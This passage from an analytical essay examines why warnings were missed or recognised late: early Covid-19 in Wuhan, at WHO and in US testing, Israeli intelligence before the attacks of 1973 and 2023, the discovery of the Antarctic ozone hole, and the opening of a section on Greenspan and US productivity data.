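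Wuhan's leaders also seem to have expected the outbreak to fade like earlier clusters of bird flu, which were short and local, according to Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national disease control centre. Yang argues that China had the data, including several genome sequences, but that officials and experts gave too much weight to the market and too little to the possibility of spread between people. Most of the lost time was spent interpreting the data, as at the Fed in September 2008.

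Evidence from outside Wuhan helped correct the mistake. Scientists in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January, so laboratories everywhere could develop tests, and Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January. A new team of experts visited Wuhan and concluded that the danger was serious. On 20 January they confirmed on national television that people were infecting each other, and three days later the government locked the city down.

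The New York Times investigation cites two studies of the delay's effect. One estimated that acting a week earlier in mid-January would have cut infections by two-thirds, and the other that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95% of them. Both figures come from models, but they are consistent with each other. If infections triple every week, a one-week delay accounts for two-thirds of them and a three-week delay for about 96%.

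### The declaration and the lost month

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. In its statement, the committee complained that it had to choose between a full emergency and none, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. A week later it recommended declaring an emergency, and the director-general did so on 30 January, when there were 98 confirmed cases in 18 countries outside China.

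WHO's member states later asked outside experts for a review. Their report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), concludes that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It also finds that WHO passed on the first alert quickly but was too cautious in interpreting it. WHO had told countries that the virus might spread between people. The Panel thinks WHO could have told them to assume that it did unless the evidence went against it, because respiratory viruses usually spread that way.

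The Panel judges the period after the declaration most harshly. It calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which most countries did little even though the declaration was the highest level of alarm in international law. It says governments did not understand how serious the threat was, and while that remained uncertain, waiting seemed less damaging than acting. Many acted only after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, although the word had no legal meaning under the regulations. By then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

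If these dates are right, an earlier declaration alone would have changed little, because WHO lost about a week in making it and governments then lost nearly six weeks. Preparedness scores did not predict which governments would be slow to act. The United States had the highest overall score on one international index of health security, and the Panel found that none of the main rankings predicted how well countries coped.

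People's difficulty with exponential growth may help to explain why waiting seemed to do little harm. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people an imaginary pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Adding the last yearly increase, 93, five times gives only 613. Two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer.

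The early Covid-19 figures were easy to misread in the same way. Between 30 January and 4 February, confirmed cases outside China rose from 98 to 176, or about 16 a day. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 740 cases by 11 March, while continuing the same percentage growth gives about 12,000. The actual number was about 37,000, partly because countries were testing more by then. Governments had epidemiologists who understood exponential growth, so the bias alone cannot explain their decisions. But ministers had to approve costly measures while reported case numbers were still small.

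### Why American tests could not find community spread

The first confirmed US patient, a man who had returned from Wuhan, went to a clinic north of Seattle on 19 January. For the next six weeks the country had too few tests and used them almost entirely on returning travellers.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, began to send test kits to state laboratories on 5 February. Each kit tested for three parts of the virus's genome. Within days, laboratories reported that the tests for two of these parts gave positive results on samples without the virus, according to SciTechDaily. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* reports that the agency traced one fault to contamination and the other to the test's design. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test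 Kit Failure* (2023) found that the CDC had no established procedure for developing a test kit and gave the laboratory in charge few resources. A working kit was ready in late February. Until the end of that month, other laboratories could not easily fill the gap because they needed an emergency authorisation before they could use their own tests on patients.

The second problem was the choice of whom to test. Until 27 February, CDC guidance gave priority to people who had travelled to an affected area or had been exposed to a known case. All 59 confirmed cases that the country reported from 19 January to that date had such a link. Laboratories that test only people with a known link will find no other cases, whether or not the virus is spreading among the general public. These 59 cases should therefore hardly have changed officials' estimates of the odds of community spread, even though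 they looked like good evidence against it.

Wuhan's rules had the same flaw, except that they required a link to a market instead of travel. In both places, the authorities collected data in a way that assumed the virus wasn't spreading among people without such a link, when they most needed to find out whether it was.

The American rule made practical sense because, when tests are scarce, using them on travellers finds more infected people per test. Still, the CDC could have reserved a small share for hospital patients with unexplained pneumonia and no travel history. Most of those tests would have come back negative, but a few positives would have shown that the assumption behind the rule was wrong.

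### What the Seattle Flu Study found

Researchers in Seattle already had the samples that were missing from the official data. The Seattle Flu Study had started in November 2018 as a citywide search for respiratory viruses. *Early Detection of Covid-19 through a Citywide Pandemic Surveillance Platform* explains that people with symptoms agreed to tests for influenza and other infections. The study also used leftover hospital samples and did not require a travel history.

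When the researchers asked to test these samples for the new virus, state and federal officials refused. According to The New York Times's *"It's Just Everywhere Already"* (2020), participants had not given permission for this use, and the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients. On 25 February the team went ahead without approval. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the team soon found the virus in a 24 February sample from a local teenager who had not travelled. Health officials learned of the case on 28 February. A few days later, regulators told the laboratory to stop testing.

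Scientists sequenced the teenager's virus on 29 February. This coronavirus picks up about two mutations a month, so the number of differences between samples roughly indicates how long ago they had a common ancestor. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) compared 455 virus genomes from the state and found that 84% belonged to one closely related group. Its common ancestor dated from about 2 February, with a plausible range of 22 January to 10 February, so by 29 February the virus had been spreading undetected for three to six weeks. Infections doubled about every 3.4 days, or grew about 70-fold in three weeks. The genomes alone could not show whether the group descended from the January traveller's virus or from a very similar virus that arrived separately. Worobey and colleagues, in the same issue of *Science*, found that public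 health efforts had eliminated early introductions on the West Coast, which makes a separate arrival more likely.

Bedford and colleagues also report that all 5,270 of the study's stored samples from 1 January to 20 February tested negative. The first positive sample was from 21 February, and 65 of the 5,112 samples from then until 15 March were positive. So even if officials had allowed testing from the start, this study would probably have found the virus only about a week earlier. The researchers estimate that about one person in 2,000 was infected on 1 March, and several thousand samples can easily miss an infection that rare. A week would still have mattered, because infections quadrupled in that time. Detecting the virus also led the authorities to test people without a travel history, and local officials quickly introduced social distancing.

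### Did officials act reasonably on what they had?

In *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Panel itself warns against treating the right decisions as obvious, because officials faced "radical uncertainty" about a new disease. Most clusters of unexplained pneumonia do not become pandemics, and the bird flu precedent was a sensible first guide to an outbreak around a market. According to an analysis in China Leadership Monitor, China's leaders largely followed established crisis procedures, with the early reporting as a major exception, and acted fast once they understood the danger.

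False alarms in public health can also do harm. In 1976 an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base led the government to vaccinate more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after the vaccine appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness. Officials who remembered this had good reason not to treat every new virus as a catastrophe.

This defence works well for the second half of December and for WHO's divided committee on 22 January. It is weaker for Wuhan's officials, who made their uncertainty worse by excluding cases and silencing doctors. It is also weak for governments in February, which knew by then that the virus spread between people and that China had locked down a city of 11 million. Some precautions, such as ordering masks, testing a few patients without a travel history and telling hospitals to prepare, would have cost little if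 the threat had faded. Several governments in Asia acted early on the same public information, many of them because they remembered SARS.

### The remedies and their record

*7-1-7* (Frieden and colleagues, 2021), published after the first year of the pandemic, proposed that countries aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one day, and complete an early response within another seven. In Wuhan, the first patients on the leaked list fell ill on 12 December and doctors were raising the alarm by about 27 December, so detection took roughly 15 days. Word then took about three days to reach Beijing. The target would have exposed both delays. It would have been less useful in the three weeks that followed, because it measures early response by tasks such as starting an investigation and obtaining a laboratory result. Wuhan did many of these promptly and still misjudged the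 outbreak. Countries that have adopted the target often miss it, but their results show where they lose time.

Wastewater monitoring deals more directly with the American problem, because infected people shed traces of the virus into the sewers whether or not they qualify for a test or feel ill. In March 2020 Dutch researchers found it in the sewage of Amersfoort six days before the city reported its first cases. The CDC started a national wastewater programme that September. In 2022 routine sewage tests in London found poliovirus, and health officials offered children extra vaccine doses before doctors had found any cases of paralysis.

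Standard sewage tests look for a known genetic sequence, so they could not have found the new coronavirus in December 2019. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can in principle reveal an unknown virus, but it is expensive and can easily miss a virus that is rare in the sample. Surveillance coverage is uneven even for familiar diseases. More than 70 countries have no WHO-designated influenza centre, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*.

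Yang describes a revised Chinese law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, that lets authorities apply the strictest measures to an outbreak before they know its cause. A second law, in force since November 2025, tightens the duty to report, and the reforms also protect people who report in good faith. Hospitals must now watch for unusual numbers of visits to fever clinics, and since February 2026 the first person to report a major outbreak can receive a reward. No comparable outbreak has tested the reforms yet. Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but doubts that the reforms have removed the career risks for local officials who pass on bad news.

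The international rules changed less. WHO sent governments the amended regulations in September 2024, and they took effect a year later, although the United States had rejected them. They add a level of alarm called the "pandemic emergency", which gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning for the first time. But this level is above the existing emergency level, and WHO's committee had asked for a lower one in January 2020.

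Countries including the United States, India and Russia had also proposed a 48-hour limit on assessment, starting when a country's official contact point receives the information (compiled in WHO, 2023). The notification article reproduced by the Council of the European Union has no such limit, and the 24 hours still run from the government's own assessment. Governments also still have a reason to delay, because a prompt report can bring travel bans, as it did for South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant in November 2021.

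## Israeli intelligence before the attacks of October 1973 and October 2023

Intelligence services have a harder job than health officials watching for viruses, because anyone planning a surprise attack tries to make the preparations look routine.

Two attacks surprised Israel even though its intelligence services had detailed evidence of the preparations. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had set up bodies to challenge its own intelligence assessments after 1973, so the 2023 attack tested those remedies.

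### The Concept

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of June 1967, and both countries wanted their land back. Small regular forces held the new front lines. Most of the army were reservists, who needed time to collect their equipment and reach the front, so Israel's defence plans depended on early warning from military intelligence.

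Israeli military intelligence relied on an assumption that came to be called "the Concept". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry after the 1973 war, the assumption was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), analysts expected Egypt to wait for long-range aircraft and for Scud missiles that could deter Israel.

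This inference was sensible at first. In 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, and the Egyptian army then collapsed in the open desert. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* recounts that Israeli intelligence had considered an Egyptian attack unlikely at least since a ceasefire in August 1970, and this judgment was correct for three years.

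The Concept failed because Egypt changed its aim. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* describes the Concept as the belief that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. In October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. Egyptian forces would cross the canal, hold a narrow strip under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and use the shock to force negotiations, which did not require a stronger air force. The rule that had predicted Egypt's behaviour since 1970 had stopped working, and Israeli intelligence did not recognise this regime change for almost a year.

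### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 an agent in Egypt warned that war was imminent. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a higher alert called Blue-White and brought forward preparations that cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war was unlikely. No attack came, so Elazar appeared to have wasted money and Zeira's reputation rose.

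Zeira had been right for the wrong reason. Sadat had intended to attack in May, but postponed the war because his Syrian ally was waiting for Soviet weapons. The alert was therefore right about his intention, although the attack did not come when expected. When an Egyptian exercise ended that month, many artillery units and much of the canal-bridging equipment stayed near the front.

Yona Bandman, who was responsible for analysing Egypt, later testified that one reason for discounting the October 1973 build-up was that a similar one in May had not led to an attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. An attacker can exploit this reaction by repeating an exercise until the defender stops responding.

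*The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* disputes that the alert was a costly overreaction. It argues that the army called up reservists for an Independence Day parade, and that its other measures were meant for the medium and long term. On this account, officials took war seriously because Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had arrived in Egypt in April, which met the Concept's condition. If so, the Concept briefly worked as an alarm rule. Egypt also received Scud missiles that summer, yet in October Zeira still thought Egypt was not ready for war. The rule required "sufficient" air power without giving a number, so analysts could always decide that Egypt needed more.

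### The last weeks before the war

At the end of September, Egypt announced an exercise along the Suez Canal for 1 to 7 October. Israeli analysts accepted this explanation for the troops arriving there, since Egypt had held similar exercises before. They thought Syria was deploying its army defensively, which was plausible because Israeli pilots had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Prime Minister Golda Meir asked why the Arabs should be afraid. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), intelligence officers replied that "the alert stems from their fear of us".

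King Hussein of Jordan met Meir secretly on 25 September. According to some accounts, he explicitly warned her of an attack by Egypt and Syria, but Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute what he told her.

Other warnings came from inside the army. On 1 and 3 October Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the command facing Egypt, gave his superior documents describing Egypt's preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. His superior did not pass them on. Another officer was reprimanded for predicting that Syria would attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

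On 4 October 1973, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know that war was two days away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Even a perfect record of those officers' conversations would therefore have supported the view that Egypt was conducting an exercise.

On 5 October 1973, after the Soviet Union had begun to fly out its advisers' families, military intelligence sent Israel's leaders a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but still rated the probability of war as low. By then, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was highly likely or certain. The leaders did not know this because they saw only the official estimate.

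At about 4.30 the next morning, new intelligence led Zeira to announce that war was coming. He expected it to start at 6 p.m., but Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m., which left Israel less than ten hours to mobilise.

### What the Agranat Commission found

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure. The officers responsible had clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised that he could always give enough warning for an orderly mobilisation, though he had no basis for such an absolute promise. His analysts had explained away many warnings as signs of an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

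Zeira had also failed to use other intelligence-gathering tools that might have cleared up the uncertainty. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whose work The Wilson Quarterly summarises, argues that Israel's leaders had put too much faith in one of these tools, which is still secret. Leaders who wrongly believe such a tool is running will be reassured when it produces no warning.

The Commission recommended the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It did not directly blame Meir or her defence minister, and it praised Meir's decision on the morning of the attack to mobilise fully. It also criticised Elazar for a mistake that had little to do with forecasting. Given the size of the forces facing Israel, it said, he should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, and a large one by 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

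The Commission also saw a structural fault. Only military intelligence produced national assessments, so ministers had nothing to compare them with. The government responded by building up research departments in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and in the Foreign Ministry. Military intelligence also created a small devil's advocate office to argue against its own conclusions. The office's nickname is *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

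### Why Betts expected the remedies to disappoint

Roberta Wohlstetter described the basic difficulty in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory information around them. American officials could read Japan's diplomatic code and had plenty of signals, but they also had reports that pointed to other targets. After the attack, it was easy to pick out the reports that mattered.

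In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) applied the same idea to Israel. He agreed that military intelligence had ample, accurate information about enemy movements but misread the intention behind them. He thought, though, that the Commission had to some extent separated signals from noise more clearly than anyone could have at the time.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, concluded that intelligence failures cannot be eliminated. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, so better analysis may change nothing. Betts argued that the usual remedies, including planning for the worst case, competing assessments, devil's advocates and merging agencies, were either impractical or created new problems as they solved old ones.

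The Blue-White alert shows the cost of preparing for the worst. When agencies produce competing assessments, a leader can choose the most convenient one, but merging the agencies would eliminate the competing assessments.

A devil's advocate's objections carry little information because he has to object whatever he believes. Suppose one estimate in twenty is wrong, and the devil's advocate objects to all the wrong estimates but also to nine in ten of the correct ones. His objection raises the probability of an error from 5% to only about 5.5%. If an ordinary analyst objected to all the wrong estimates and only one in ten of the correct ones, an objection would raise it to about 34%. A devil's advocate office that objected so rarely would be more convincing, but it would no longer be doing the job it was set up to do.

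### Hamas's attack plan

In 2023 Israeli officials shared an assumption about Hamas that resembled the Concept. They thought Israel had deterred Hamas, and that the group cared more about governing Gaza and the money Gazans earned in Israel than about war. In December 2022 the director of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, said publicly that he expected several years of quiet, but added that his role was "to always doubt something".

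Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, trace this assumption to the prime minister's office. They argue that Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to contain Hamas because its rule in Gaza kept the Palestinians divided and made a Palestinian state less likely, and that intelligence officers adapted to his priorities. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy.

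The army had a copy of Hamas's plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Israeli intelligence discovered an early version in 2018 and obtained a detailed one in May 2022. The plan was to overrun the army division around Gaza and attack nearby communities. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it described forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was about to launch. In 2022 the army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice.

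Many people who needed the plan never saw it. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, learned of it only after the attack. No one briefed the head of the Operations Division either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Some officers who read the 2022 version did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for years. Reports conflict on how much politicians knew. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that anyone had told them, but Ynetnews reports that information about the plan reached Netanyahu in 2018.

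The Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, had prepared for a surprise attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight points. On 7 October thousands of people crossed the border, and Hamas breached the fence in at least 60 places.

Junior staff gave the most accurate warnings. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes the warnings of a sergeant known as "V" in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit. She wrote that Hamas had practised its attack plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, reported men with maps digging near the fence, first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. One commander threatened to court-martial an observer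 if she kept talking about such "nonsense".

Few people were available to check these reports. After Hamas fired more than 4,000 rockets in 2021, the army moved its intelligence effort to rockets and left three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces.

### How the remedies of 1973 performed

The rival assessment units hardly competed on Gaza. Hanauer and Connell found that the Mossad and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, supplied little analysis of threats from Gaza. A government committee had proposed a centre to combine all the agencies' intelligence for the cabinet, but Jones and Pinfold report that Israel never created it.

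By 2023 the IDF's devil's advocate unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, but its head warned four times between 21 and 27 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He sent two papers to decision-makers in the army and the government, and argued his case at two meetings, one chaired by Haliva. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes his reasoning that Hamas wanted to respond to Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and to a recovery of the rival Palestinian Authority. This explained why Hamas might act, but not when or how. Nobody changed the official assessment, and Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger office would have persuaded anyone.

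The army had also set up "red teams", groups that test a plan or belief by taking the opponent's side. Unlike the devil's advocate, their members did not have to disagree, so their opinion should have been more informative. But at the end of September they largely endorsed the prevailing view that Hamas's leader did not want an escalation. They were due to submit further conclusions in November.

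### The night of 6 October 2023

On the evening and night before the October 2023 attack, Israeli military intelligence and the Southern Command received at least five warning signs. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* lists them in its summary of an army inquiry published in February 2025. They included unusual movements of Hamas's rockets and dozens of Israeli SIM cards that Hamas members had activated in their phones. Officers found an innocent explanation for each sign, much as their predecessors had in 1973.

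| Explanation | In 1973 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It is an exercise | Egypt's build-up at the canal | Unusual activity by Hamas in Gaza |
| They are afraid of us | Syria's deployment | Unusual activity after leaked Israeli talk of killing Hamas leaders |
| It has happened before | A similar build-up in May 1973 | Earlier activations of SIM cards |

Reports conflict on how unusual the SIM card activations were. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) described a far larger number than before, spread over a wider area. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet's own inquiry found Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier. If Shin Bet is right, the officers had a much better reason to stay calm.

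They also judged the signs one by one. Suppose the chance of a major attack on a given night was one in a thousand, and each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign would raise the chance to only 0.2%, but five independent signs would raise it to about 3%. The true figure would have been lower, because one exercise could have produced several of the signs. At 3%, an attack would still have been unlikely, but the risk would have been about thirty times the usual one, which could justify waking the soldiers.

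Senior officers discussed the signs by telephone and agreed that there was almost no chance of an attack in the next few hours, according to Israel Hayom (2026). They did not raise even the lowest level of intelligence alert, partly because Hamas might have noticed and realised Israel was listening. The 671 soldiers on duty around Gaza stayed at their normal readiness, and 157 of them died in the attack. Halevi ordered a review that questioned whether Hamas really wanted to avoid war, but only a few hours before the attack.

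### What the inquiries have found since 2025

The Agranat Commission blamed the 1973 failure on a single body that controlled every assessment. The February 2025 inquiry concluded that the army would probably have issued an alert in October 2023 if one authority had seen all the information. These findings support Betts's point that a remedy for one failure can contribute to another, though they do not quite contradict each other, since one body can collect all the evidence while several interpret it.

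In November 2025 a committee of experts under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reported on 25 of the army's own inquiries. It found that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", and that the surprise did not come from a lack of information (Lappin, 2025, *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*). It blamed failures across the army, including the general staff, military intelligence and the Southern Command. *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* (Bob) reports that the army will have to redo five of the inquiries.

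Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Roni Numa, the retired general in charge of a separate investigation of Jericho Wall, on one cause. He said in July 2026 that he was shocked that some officers had wanted to replace Arabic-speaking listeners with speech-to-text software. The software could not interpret what Hamas members meant by their words.

All these inquiries were internal to the army or Shin Bet, and could not examine the government's decisions as a state commission could. In October 2026 politicians were still arguing about who should appoint such a commission, according to *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026).

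### Could anyone have prevented the surprises?

Wohlstetter's account fits 2023 less well than Pearl Harbor. Israel had Hamas's attack plan, and several junior analysts understood it. Hanauer and Connell therefore blame leaders who refused to accept connections that their analysts had made. But the plan did not reveal when, or even whether, Hamas would use it. Hamas came close to attacking in the spring of both 2022 and 2023, and the officer who had written the plan opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Hamas. An analyst who had predicted an attack in either spring would have been right about the danger but would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

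Some defenders of the officers of 1973 make a similar argument. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* points out that analysts must always choose a working assumption, and that any assumption may be wrong. This explains why the officers adopted the Concept, but it does not excuse the reprimand or an official estimate that hid the views of most senior analysts.

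Others doubt that a better forecast would have helped much. Doran argues in *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War* that Israeli leaders would have underestimated the force of the 1973 attack even if they had known it was coming. But the commander of one of the first battalions to respond in 2023 said that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads and had his soldiers equipped and in position.

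The record is also biased towards failure. Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings often go unnoticed, because nobody can prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. If defenders mobilise and the attacker calls off the operation, the warning looks mistaken. Researchers can count the surprises but not the attacks that warnings prevented, so they cannot tell how often a service with devil's advocates and rival units does better than one without them.

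Even if Betts is right that no reform can eliminate surprise, an army can still limit the damage. One way, implied by the Agranat Commission's criticism of Elazar, is to base precautions on what the other side is able to do, even when its intentions are unclear. Elazar did this in part. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October 1973 and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira thought war very unlikely. But he held off calling up the reserves, and Harkabi, in *Interlude complacent alert*, attributes the delay partly to a fear that mobilising would itself lead to escalation. In 2023 the simplest precautions carried less risk of escalation. The army's inquiry found that it could have made its troops more ready the night before the attack without exposing its sources.

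## Three changes that one observer saw before the others

The junior Israeli analysts and the superiors who overruled them mostly read the same reports. In each of three other cases (Antarctic ozone, US productivity and the Omicron variant of Covid-19), observers watched the same change with different instruments, records or checks, and one of them recognised it first. These cases make it easier to see how much early recognition depended on how people observed and how much on luck.

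### The hole in the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Scientists measure the total ozone above a place in Dobson units. One hundred units is enough ozone to form a layer of pure gas one millimetre thick at ground level.

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Scientists expected the loss to appear first about 40 kilometres up, and total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). But in May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in spring ozone over Antarctica. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over their Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the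 ozone hole*. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) pointed out that the reassuring forecasts came from models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north, and that people often accepted these forecasts as estimates for the whole world.

NASA, the US space agency, had been measuring ozone from its Nimbus-7 satellite since late 1978. In the popular story, repeated in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA's computers ignored readings outside the expected range, and its scientists found the ozone hole only when they went back to the data after the British discovery.

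The NASA team gives a different account. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, published a letter from Richard McPeters, who traced the story to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The software marked values below 180 units as suspect but kept them. Such values called for caution because the instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, some of them faulty, and nobody had reliably reported a value that low before 1983. The software also could not reliably process values far outside the range of 200 to 650 units, because it calculated total ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles that covered only that range.

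The team was about nine months behind and did not process the October 1983 data until mid-1984. It then noticed the jump in suspect values within hours. After ruling out a fault in the satellite, it compared the data with readings from the South Pole ground station, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had used the wrong wavelengths. Correct readings for 1984 arrived that October and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague, which took place in August 1985, three months after the British paper appeared.

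These accounts come from people defending their own work, but the conference summary supports them. By the dates they give, about eight months passed before the team processed the data, six more before it was confident enough to report them, and another eight before the conference. The software's flag added very little to this delay, and it drew the team's attention to the hole.

The threshold had a different weakness, which the popular story misses. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, give October satellite values for the band between 70 and 80 degrees south:

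| October | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value (Dobson units) | 235 | 212 | 206 | 186 | 166 | 162 |
| Average (Dobson units) | 333 | 270 | 266 | 283 | 245 | 240 |

The lowest value fell every year but did not drop below 180 until 1983. In 1980 the average was already well below the range of 306 to 337 that an earlier satellite had recorded from 1970 to 1972. A check that compared each October with previous ones could therefore have raised an alarm years before a fixed limit did. But the team had reasons to distrust the trend. Dirt on the optics had degraded the instrument within a year of launch, an international panel had judged it unfit to detect the small changes that models predicted, and a correction became available only around 1983. The figures in the table are probably more accurate than anything the team had at the time.

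The British could trust their measurements, which ran almost without a break from 1957 and were made with a type of instrument that had hardly changed. Grevsmühl (2017), in *A visual history of the ozone hole*, attributes their paper's persuasiveness partly to this record.

They also had someone who compared readings from different years. Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the Survey in 1977, was entering a backlog of about ten years of handwritten readings into a computer. He wanted to reassure the public that spray cans were not harming the ozone layer, but found that recent October values were lower than the old ones. In *Jon Shanklin*, an interview with Norton (1999), he suggested that the backlog may have helped, because someone who handles readings as they arrive has less reason to look back a decade. He dated his first suspicions to the late 1970s but warned that later events might have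 affected his memory.

Joseph Farman, who led the work, was not convinced at first. October ozone depends on when the polar air warms in spring, so a few low years could have been chance. Earlier work had also suggested looking for a trend in autumn, when values vary least. The Survey ran a new instrument next to the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. Shanklin wrote a draft in November 1984 showing that the decline was systematic, and his colleague Brian Gardiner then pressed Farman to publish. So the British, too, recognised the decline years after it began. Even with measurements up to 1987, Hartmann and colleagues could not determine whether it had begun abruptly at the end of the 1970s or more gradually before that.

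The ground and satellite teams each had readings that could have supported the other's. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites confirmed his low values. The letter reached people who worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that they passed it on to the satellite team. That team could not have answered before mid-1984, but it would then have known of a ground station that agreed with its readings. Halley's data were also missing from the international archive where the team looked for a comparison. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames this kind of poor communication more than overconfidence in software.

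Luck largely decided who published first. Halley happened to lie near the centre of the hole, the South Pole observers made a mistake, and the Survey had considered ending its ozone measurements to save money. Japanese scientists had also reported low values from their own station in 1984, but their record was patchier and their report attracted little notice. Schmidt thinks one of the other groups would soon have announced the hole if Farman's had not. Luck had much less to do with why the British result was convincing, because that took decades of consistent measurements.

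Scientists agreed that ozone had fallen before they agreed on why. The British paper attributed the loss to CFCs, but scientists took changes in air circulation or solar activity seriously as explanations until NASA's 1987 field measurements.

### Greenspan and the productivity figures

Productivity here means output per hour worked. When it grows faster, the economy can expand faster without pushing up prices, so a central bank has less reason to raise interest rates. Economists now generally date the acceleration in US productivity growth to about 1995. In *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, Anderson and Kliesen (2011) used the Fed's transcripts to trace how its rate-setting committee came to accept that productivity was growing faster. They found that Alan Greenspan persuaded his colleagues almost single-handedly.

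Greenspan discussed two possible explanations at length in December 1992, when output per hour was rising after a recession. Firms might only be using their existing staff and equipment more fully, which would raise productivity for a while and then stop. Or the long-run growth rate of productivity might have increased because software had finally made computers useful. He said it would take time to find out which was right.

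The official figures gave him little support. Productivity had grown 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995, and the White House's economic advisers projected 1.2% a year up to 2002. The first estimates for 1995 and 1996 fitted that projection.

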